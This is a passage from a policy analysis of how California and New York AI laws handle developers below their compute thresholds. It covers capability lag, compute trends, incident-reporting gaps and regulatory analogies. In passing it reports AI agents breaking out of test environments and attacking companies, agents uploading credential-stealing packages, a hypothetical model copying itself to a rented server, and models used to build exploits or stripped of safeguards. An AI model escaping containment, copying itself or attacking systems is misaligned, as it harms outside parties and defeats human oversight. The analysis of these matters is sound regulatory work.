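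The calculation assumes that defenders start work on the day a leader reaches the capability. It also assumes that their defenses work perfectly once finished and not before, that followers publish their models as soon as they catch up, and that nobody steals or misuses the leader's model in the meantime. The first assumption is especially optimistic. If followers are four months behind and defenders need three months to prepare, but the leader takes two months to discover the capability and tell anyone, the defenses will be ready a month after the followers catch up.

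The same formula can be used to estimate what a law on followers could achieve. If preparation takes 24 months and the lag is four months, a rule that delays every follower, including foreign ones, by three months reduces exposure from 20 months to 17. The extra time is useful, but a three-month delay could not replace the defenses. If preparation takes only three months, the delay is unnecessary unless the warning comes late.

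Some dangers don't fit this pattern, because each new software fix creates another period of exposure. In an October 2026 report that Epoch AI lists, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received them, at roughly $1,000 per release. An open-weight model can already do this, so defenders have only the time between a fix's publication and its installation.

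AI capabilities also keep spreading after the first open release. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier models within a year. At that point an attacker no longer needs to rent computing power, so a cloud company has no customer to check.

### Biological weapons

Most of the evidence on lag concerns hacking, because a computer can score whether a simulated attack worked. Testing whether a model helps someone do laboratory work is much harder.

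Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial of this in February 2026. In summer 2025, they assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with only the internet on laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the main workflow, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet-only group.

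The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It doesn't rule out that the models helped, because so few people in either group finished that even a doubled success rate would have been hard to detect. It also doesn't cover people with some laboratory training, who may make better use of a model's advice. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

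With a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would have reached the general level of the trial's models by early 2026. The trial's reassuring result therefore applies to followers' older models but may not apply to their current ones.

The idea that large companies meet dangers first is weakest for specialized biology models. Pilz and colleagues note that an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train. That is a millionth of California's threshold. Evo 2, a DNA model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters. By the usual rule of thumb, that took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations.

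In 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used related models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs worked. These viruses don't infect people, and Arc had left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data.

In this field the leading developer may be a nonprofit or a university laboratory, with no larger company ahead of it whose models would reveal the danger first. Its model could score very poorly on a general benchmark and still be the best in the world at designing a virus. But using such a model takes considerable expertise, so it probably helps a novice less than it helps a trained biologist.

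### How careful the followers are

Two equally capable models can add different amounts of risk if one developer takes more care. For its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, had a panel of experts grade eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba a D−.

These grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive company could score badly. Richer companies also don't always score higher. Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, did no better than Z.ai. A law that exempts developers by revenue will therefore not reliably separate careful developers from careless ones.

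Government tests give more direct evidence. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were much more likely than American ones to carry out harmful requests when testers tried to bypass their safeguards. GLM-5.2 did better in some respects. CAISI reports that it refused most openly malicious cyber requests and was moderately resistant to publicly known methods of bypassing its safeguards. But it never refused to develop a working attack when the request didn't sound malicious, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI measured how readily and in how much detail it answered the biology questions, but not whether the answers were correct.

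Good refusals would help only a little, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards. The developer's most important decision is whether to publish the parameters at all. Axios reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards and gave selected security partners access. Two weeks is very little time for defenders, but the delay shows that a developer behind the frontier may recognize a danger and act on it without being legally required to.

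Open models can also reduce risk. When OpenAI's models broke into the hosting company Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the same systems can stop millions of attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organization, considers this overstated, because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week.

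Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, while Delangue's argument is stronger for companies with skilled security staff. An open release may therefore protect well-defended organizations while exposing poorly defended ones.

### What 10^26 operations will buy later

California's and New York's compute threshold is fixed, but developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the requirement for language models halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a plausible halving time of 5 to 14 months. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model that takes 10^26 operations today, if the requirement fell threefold or sixfold a year.

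| Yearly fall | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Sixfold | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

At the illustrative prices used earlier, the run would cost $140 million today. After two years it would cost about $16 million at the slower rate and $4 million at the faster one, even if chip prices did not fall. By then, at the faster, sixfold rate, the hypothetical small developer could use a run of 3 × 10^24 operations to train a model that matched one trained at today's legal threshold.

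This estimate assumes that the rate stays constant and that the small developer knows the best methods. Leading companies now publish few of their methods, so followers may get the savings later. The estimate also treats capability as a single quantity, although the cost of developing skill at hacking or biology could fall faster or more slowly than the cost of general ability.

Past models fit the slower rate reasonably well. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on Epoch's index 21 months later with 3.3 × 10^24, about a sixth as much. The compute needed fell by a factor of nearly three each year, or somewhat more after allowing for DeepSeek-V3's higher score. Some of the difference may reflect DeepSeek's data and later training, and the compute figures are estimates.

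Further training of an existing base model can quickly raise a particular capability. KrASIA reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54% on a test of exploiting software flaws, up from 24% for GLM-5.2 two months earlier, with the same base model. SB 53 counts this further training toward its compute threshold, but a developer that starts far below the threshold can add a lot of training without reaching it.

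The leading open-weight developers seem to have used far less training compute than the threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's highest estimate in May 2026 for a recent open-weight model was 9.7 × 10^24, about a tenth of the threshold, for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Alibaba, which also makes open-weight models, may have used more for Qwen3-Max, about 1.5 × 10^25, but it offers that model only as a hosted service. DeepSeek had roughly tripled its training compute in the 16 months since DeepSeek-V3, and at that pace it would not cross 10^26 until early 2029. Even OpenAI's GPT-5 may have fallen below the threshold, at an estimated 6.6 × 10^25, although Epoch marks that figure as speculative.

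More models will cross the threshold as budgets grow. Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 would exceed the European threshold of 10^25. They expected the number of new models crossing each threshold to rise every year. A fixed threshold will therefore eventually cover many developers behind the frontier, but this may happen years after their models have matched the ones that first worried legislators.

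Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. They forecast that it would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. If the largest run was Grok 4, at Epoch's speculative estimate of 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, which would cover GPT-5 but not V4 Pro.

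A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the number of covered models steady, which suits a law meant mainly to gather information about new dangers from the leading developers. But it would also exempt developers behind the frontier as the largest run grows. For a fixed danger, such as help with a known pathogen, the threshold would have to fall over time instead.

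## Whether a report on exempt developers can work

A report on exempt developers can fail because its author never learns of the danger, or because legislators get a clear warning and do nothing. California and New York collect information about frontier developers, but very little of it would concern other developers. It is harder to predict whether legislators would act on a good report. Regulators in other fields have exempted small firms and then monitored them, with very mixed results.

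### What officials would hear from inside a company

Suppose the hypothetical small developer's open-weight model copies itself to a rented server during testing, and an engineer deletes the copy before it does any harm. Nobody at the company has to report the incident to California or New York.

California's Office of Emergency Services takes reports of critical safety incidents, but only frontier developers have to send them. The incident section of SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, also encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the compute threshold, but this doesn't extend to companies that make only smaller models. The provision also conflicts with the law's definitions, under which, strictly read, only an incident involving a frontier model can be a critical safety incident. A sensible official would overlook the conflict, but a company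 that didn't want to report could cite it as a reason not to.

Legislators could easily extend the encouragement to every developer, but it probably wouldn't produce many reports. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that European regulators should reward companies for reporting, perhaps by protecting them from sanctions, as in aviation. American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation if they report it to NASA within ten days. But immunity only helps someone who could otherwise be penalized, and SB 53 has no penalties for developers it doesn't cover.

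Even companies with legal reporting duties can leave incidents unreported. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents uploaded hundreds of packages to a public registry of Ruby software, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report this to the EU's AI Office, possibly because the European definition of a serious incident is unclear.

Members of the public can use the same Californian portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A biologist who got alarmingly good advice on a pathogen from a downloaded model might report it there. But a report has to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and an event involving a model below the threshold doesn't qualify. Three of the four types of incident also require that someone has already been harmed. The office must review developers' reports but only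 "may" review the public's, and its yearly summary covers only the incidents it has reviewed. It could therefore leave a good tip unread without breaking the law. The New York State Legislature adopted the same arrangement, including the optional review.

Employees might be the best source, because they see a model before anyone outside does. California's special whistleblower protections cover only frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the definitions on FindLaw. A safety engineer at a leading company can safely warn the Attorney General about that company's small models, but an engineer doing the same job at a small developer has only the general whistleblower law and the Attorney General's hotline, which are both for reports of illegal conduct. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according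 to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

According to CalMatters (2025), journalists and researchers can't get California's incident reports through public records requests either, and even the copies legislators receive may have trade secrets redacted.

LawAI has proposed amendments to SB 53 that would fix many of these faults. Frontier developers would have to report incidents with any of their foundation models, including unfinished ones, as well as near misses. The Office of Emergency Services could compel records and testimony. One reason LawAI gives for dropping the compute test from incident reporting is that public data does not show whether the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face took more than 10^26 operations to train. If outsiders can't tell whether that model passed the threshold, they have little hope of telling whether models from unknown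 companies did. But LawAI's reporting duty would still apply only to frontier developers, so a small developer would not have to report.

### What outside tests and estimates miss

An official who hears nothing from the company has to rely on evidence that other people gather for their own reasons.

| Source | What it could reveal about an uncovered developer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Government evaluations | Dangerous abilities in a well-known model | Obscure developers, and unreleased models unless the developer shares them |
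| Private evaluators | The same, sometimes in more depth | Models that no customer or researcher has a reason to test |
| Published compute estimates | Models approaching the legal threshold | Models that are dangerous despite using little compute |
| Academic research | New kinds of danger, especially in biology | Anything that happened since the research began |
| Hosting sites | New open-weight models and their popularity | Hosted services and models that a developer keeps in-house |
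| European regulators | Incidents with models above 10^25 operations | Smaller models, and perhaps models never sold in the EU |
| Victims | An attack that someone traces to a model | Dangers that have not yet caused harm |

The government evaluations in the previous section are good, but they cover only a handful of famous models and came out weeks after the models were released. For an open-weight model, that is too late to stop the release. Testers also tend to examine a model roughly as the developer supplied it, but an attacker may train it further.

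The European channel could help with the hypothetical company that has $50 billion in revenue and a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. If the company sells the model in the EU, it must report serious incidents there, and LawAI notes that European regulators can share such information with American counterparts. It is less clear whether a state office would count as a counterpart. It is also uncertain whether the AI Act applies to models that a company uses only internally.

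Unreleased models are the worst gap. Suppose a laboratory trains a capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations, never sells it, and uses it to write software and run experiments. Hosting sites would not list the model, outside evaluators would have no access to it, and Californian law would not require the laboratory to file anything. Officials would probably learn of the danger only if an employee took the personal risk of reporting it or the model attacked somebody outside the laboratory. They could not use a power to demand information until they knew that the laboratory existed.

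Specialized biology models are nearly as hard to follow. Universities and nonprofits often publish detailed papers about them, which helps, but the papers may come out only when the models do. New York's law also exempts academic research on AI at the state's accredited universities, so it would impose no duties on a model from that research even if the model were large and general enough to count as a frontier model.

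### Power plants: 21 years from exemption to standards

In the Clean Air Act Amendments of November 1990, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit toxic air pollution from many industries. It made a partial exception for power plants that burn coal or oil, because their emissions might fall anyway under other parts of the law, including its acid rain program. The EPA had to study the danger that would remain and report to Congress within three years with possible ways to control it. It then had to regulate the plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary."

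The EPA finished the study in February 1998, more than four years late. It then used its power to demand information, requiring coal plants to report how much mercury their fuel contained and about 80 of them to test their chimney emissions. In December 2000 it found that regulation was appropriate and necessary. A new administration reversed that decision in 2005, and a federal appeals court threw out the reversal in 2008. The EPA published standards in February 2012, and most plants had until April 2015 to comply.

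Two months after that deadline, the Supreme Court held 5–4 in *Michigan v. EPA* that the agency should have considered cost before finding regulation appropriate. The EPA had estimated that the standards would cost $9.6 billion a year. It valued the benefits it could price at $4 million to $6 million for reducing mercury and the other toxic pollutants, and at least $37 billion when it included the accompanying fall in soot and similar particles. The appeals court left the standards in place while the agency redid its finding.

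Environmental groups could sue over the missed deadline, and settlements later set dates for the 2000 finding and the final standards. California's July 2025 clause would have given nobody a date to enforce. The dispute over cost also suggests that officials should estimate the cost of each remedy when they report a danger.

The comparison with AI breaks down because AI changes much faster. A coal plant emitted much the same pollutants in 1998 as in 1990, so a late study still described the right problem. If the compute needed for a given AI capability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 2,000 in seven years, and a study that took that long would be badly out of date. The EPA also didn't need a new law after making its finding. If it had, regulating the plants might well have taken longer.

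### Private-fund advisers: exempt, but still filing

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates firms that manage other people's investments. In the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, Congress ended an exemption from SEC registration that many hedge fund managers had used. It created new exemptions for venture capital advisers of any size and for advisers who manage only private funds, with less than $150 million under management in the United States. Congress still told the SEC to make these exempt advisers keep records and file reports.

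Exempt investment advisers fill in part of the form that registered advisers use. That part covers the firm's owners and disciplinary history, and the size and auditor of each fund, and anyone can read it online. The first filings were due at the end of March 2012, 20 months after the law passed, and several thousand firms now file. If a yearly filing shows that a private-fund adviser has reached $150 million in assets, the firm generally has 90 days to apply for registration. The SEC can inspect exempt advisers, although it said at the start that it did not plan to do so routinely.

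This is probably the best template for finding out about AI developers the laws don't cover. Developers could use a similar form to report the training compute of their largest model, whether they plan to publish its parameters, which danger tests they have run and whom to contact. If 500 developers each spent $2,000 on the form, the total would be $1 million, half of what one large developer would spend on full compliance under the earlier assumptions.

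But the SEC's threshold is based on a fund's assets, which an auditor can check. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, so a developer could fill in the whole form truthfully without revealing that its model is dangerous. A yearly form would also miss a model trained and released between filings, so the form for AI would have to be due before each release. Fund managers also need banks, auditors and investors who expect them to obey the rules, while someone who uploads a model under a false name does not.

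### Small farms: an exemption officials can withdraw

Congress used a different method in the Food Safety Modernization Act of January 2011. Farms with average food sales below $500,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, are exempt from most of the law's produce standards if they sell mainly to consumers, or to restaurants and shops in the same state or within 275 miles. Small food processors have a similar exemption. Congress also ordered a study of food processors by size, due in 18 months, to help define "very small" processors. Health officials continued to investigate outbreaks.

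The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can withdraw the exemption from one farm without affecting the others. It may do so if an investigation links an outbreak directly to that farm, or if conditions there make withdrawal necessary to prevent an outbreak. It must first give the farmer written notice and 15 days to respond. After an order, the farmer usually has 120 days to comply and 15 days to appeal.

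The FDA completed these procedures in November 2015, almost five years after the Act, and the largest farms began complying with the produce standards in January 2018. Public examples of a withdrawal are hard to find. Perhaps the threat is enough, or the FDA prefers faster tools such as recalls and warning letters.

An AI regulator would have more trouble establishing the facts. Laboratories can match the bacteria in a patient to the bacteria on a farm, but an attacker who ran a model offline may leave nothing to match. The power to act on dangerous conditions before anyone falls ill would be more useful, as long as officials could test the model first. But 120 days is too long to wait when a developer plans to publish the model's parameters in two months. A published model would also be harder to recall than contaminated lettuce, because copies of the model last indefinitely, while any lettuce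 the FDA fails to remove will rot.

### Small but risky websites

Britain's Online Safety Act of October 2023 places extra duties on certain large online services. Ministers set the thresholds after advice from Ofcom, the communications regulator. The House of Lords amended the bill so that ministers could include small, dangerous sites in the top category, but ministers still based the thresholds partly on size in the regulations they made in February 2025. The top category covers services with more than 34 million British users if they recommend content, or more than 7 million if they also let users forward it.

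Small sites that host users' content are exempt only from these extra duties. They must still assess the risk of illegal content and deal with it, and Ofcom can demand information from them and fine them. In September 2024 Ofcom told the government it would set up a taskforce for "small but risky" services. The basic duties on illegal content took effect on March 17, 2025. Just over three weeks later, Ofcom began investigating a suicide forum, its first investigation of an individual service under the Act.

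The Act also requires Ofcom to list services approaching the top category, meaning those that have the relevant features and at least 75% of the required number of users. This part went slowly. Ofcom planned to publish its register of large services in summer 2025 but postponed it after the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged the thresholds in court. In late 2025 it was aiming to publish in July 2026, nearly three years after the Act became law.

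A list of services close to a size threshold would also miss the suicide forum, because 75% of a 7-million-user threshold is still 5.25 million users. An equivalent list for SB 53 would cover models trained with more than 7.5 × 10^25 operations. It would usefully include the rich company's model, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, but would miss the small developer's model, trained with 3 × 10^24.

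Ofcom also has an easier job in some ways, because its staff can visit a website and read it, but it has the same trouble with foreign companies that California would have. In October 2025 it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering its demands for information. By then 4chan had sued Ofcom in an American court.

The British example supports giving every developer at least a small duty. Ofcom acted quickly on the forum because the law already covered it, while its work on the larger services had to wait for thresholds, a register and a judge's ruling.

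### Whether legislators would act

In each of these cases, officials could do something about exempt firms without a new statute, so none shows how legislators respond when they receive only a report. A better test was under way in California at the end of 2026.

On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws by November 16, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He acted after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their testing environments and attacked outside companies. The recommendations appeared on November 18. They include independent auditing, a 48-hour deadline for incident reports and a power to order emergency shutdowns, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports.

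None of this was law when the report was published, and legislators were not due back until December 7. But conditions for action were unusually good. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the speaker of the Assembly had called AI safety a top priority and that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, had promised to follow through. Democrats held more than two-thirds of both houses, enough to make a statute take effect immediately if they agree.

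A report on uncovered developers would probably arrive in worse conditions. The September order followed attacks by the most famous AI companies, and the public already knew about them. A warning based on test scores and estimates that an obscure start-up might release something dangerous would compete with hundreds of bills for legislators' attention. The November report shows that a few officials and outside experts can produce detailed proposals in two months when a governor sets a deadline, but not that legislators would read such proposals without a crisis.

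The November recommendations might narrow the gap. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) advertises "baseline standards for all AI developers." If legislators took "all" literally, small developers would have duties for the first time. If they added the new standards to SB 53 and kept its definitions, "all" might mean only frontier developers. It is unclear from the press release which reading is right. The release also promises oversight of "powerful AI models," and CalMatters describes the proposed whistleblower changes as covering contractors and former employees but does not mention people who work for uncovered developers.

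### What a useful report would contain

The report's author should publish the indicators before gathering the evidence. Otherwise officials can wait to see a score and then decide whether it is high enough to cause concern, based on whether they already favor regulation. Suitable indicators include a model's score on a named test of dangerous capabilities after further training, how much the model adds to what available open-weight models can already do, the number of developers outside the law that have trained a model with more than 10^24 operations, and how many of those developers refused to answer questions.

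Each indicator needs its own evidence and level of confidence. Officials might be nearly certain of a model's training compute and fairly sure of its test score, but know almost nothing about whether it would help a novice in a real laboratory. A single overall rating such as "moderate risk" hides these differences, and legislators need to know them to choose between a cheap precaution and an expensive one.

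The report should give the cost and draft text of each remedy, and include doing nothing as an option. Drafting needs care because both state laws define key terms using other defined terms. New York's Act, for example, defines a "model weight" as a parameter in a frontier model, so a new duty to protect the "model weights" of smaller models would have no effect. Writing out the text would let officials catch such errors before a company's lawyer does.

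Finally, the report should name a date for the legislature's response. British ministers must respond to the yearly progress report of the independent Climate Change Committee by October 15. A legislature can't easily bind itself in the same way, but it can make a failure to respond easier to see. California already has an online register of the reports that agencies owe the Legislature. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the due dates for the incident summary through 2038, with a column for the date of filing. Adding a column for the Legislature's response would cost almost nothing.

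### A sketch of a report on one model

In the earlier example, a Californian regulator learns on October 1, 2027, that the small developer will publish its model on December 1. After extra biology training, the model scores 62 on the virus test, above the danger level of 60. Suppose the test has 200 questions and the best open-weight model already available scores 55 after the same training. On October 15, the regulator might send legislators this report:

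| Indicator | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model is outside the law | The developer's bills show about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold | High |
| It reaches the danger level after further training | It scores 62%, but with 200 questions its long-run score could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 69% | Moderate |
| It adds to what attackers already have | It scores 7 points more than the best available open-weight model, a gap that could be luck | Low |
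| It would help a novice in a real laboratory | No trial of this model or a similar one | Very low |
| The release is irreversible | The developer has confirmed in writing that it will publish the parameters on December 1 | High |

The regulator could then offer legislators three options. They could pay $10,000 for another test in six months and otherwise do nothing. They could require notice and a test before the open release of any model trained with more than 10^24 operations, which would cost developers about $400,000 a year if 40 of them each spent $10,000. Or they could require DNA suppliers to screen orders, at no cost to the developers.

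A draft notice requirement might read: "At least 30 days before making the parameters of a foundation model available to the public, a person who trained the model using more than 10^24 operations shall send the Office the results of a test designated by the Office." This would cover the small developer's next model, but probably not a customer who downloads the current one, adds a little biology training and uploads the result, unless legislators specified that the original developer's compute also counts.

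The regulator could ask the chairs of the relevant committees to answer by February 1, 2028, a few weeks before the usual deadline for introducing bills. That is too late to affect the December release.

The public version of the report shouldn't name the model or explain which questions it answered well, since that would tell attackers what to download. The regulator could send those details to a few legislators in confidence. But it would have to publish enough for outsiders to judge its reasoning. Otherwise, companies could fairly complain that the state was using secret evidence to argue for new duties.

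### Whether a report gives false comfort

A duty to report on exempt developers may reassure people without making them safer. Legislators can tell voters that an official is watching these developers, even if the official has no staff, no power to question them and no access to unreleased models. People can then mistake a report that lists no problems for proof that none exist.

Readers can't judge how much a report of no dangerous models should reassure them unless they know how hard officials looked. Suppose legislators think there is a 20% chance that some uncovered developer has a dangerous model, and the yearly report finds none. If officials would have noticed such a model only one time in three, the chance falls only to about 14%. If they would have noticed it nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 2%.

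SB 53 mentions potential future risks from smaller systems only in its findings, but people already read more into the law than that. *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), by the law firm ZwillGen, says that the law "addresses potential future risks from smaller systems."

Defenders of reporting can reply that a warning on record is still useful even if legislators ignore it. Those legislators could not later claim they hadn't been warned. A journalist or political opponent could ask why they did nothing, and the next legislature could start from the evidence instead of gathering it again. If the developer also received a copy and went ahead, its victims could more easily argue in court that the harm was foreseeable. This argument is strongest when the report contains a specific finding, and it does little to justify a yearly letter that only recommends no change.

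Officials can make the report less falsely reassuring by stating what they could not examine. For example, "We found no dangerous model among the 14 we tested, and 26 developers did not answer us" is more useful and much less reassuring than "We found no dangerous model." If many developers kept refusing to answer, that would itself be a reason to give the regulator power to demand answers.

A written finding can constrain later officials when the law attaches a consequence to it, as the EPA's 2000 finding on power plants did. When a new administration tried to drop that finding, the court ruled that the agency could not take the plants off its list for regulation without first meeting conditions set by Congress. A Californian report would have no such protection, so a later official could contradict it the following year in a single paragraph, unless legislators had required a point-by-point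 answer to the earlier evidence.
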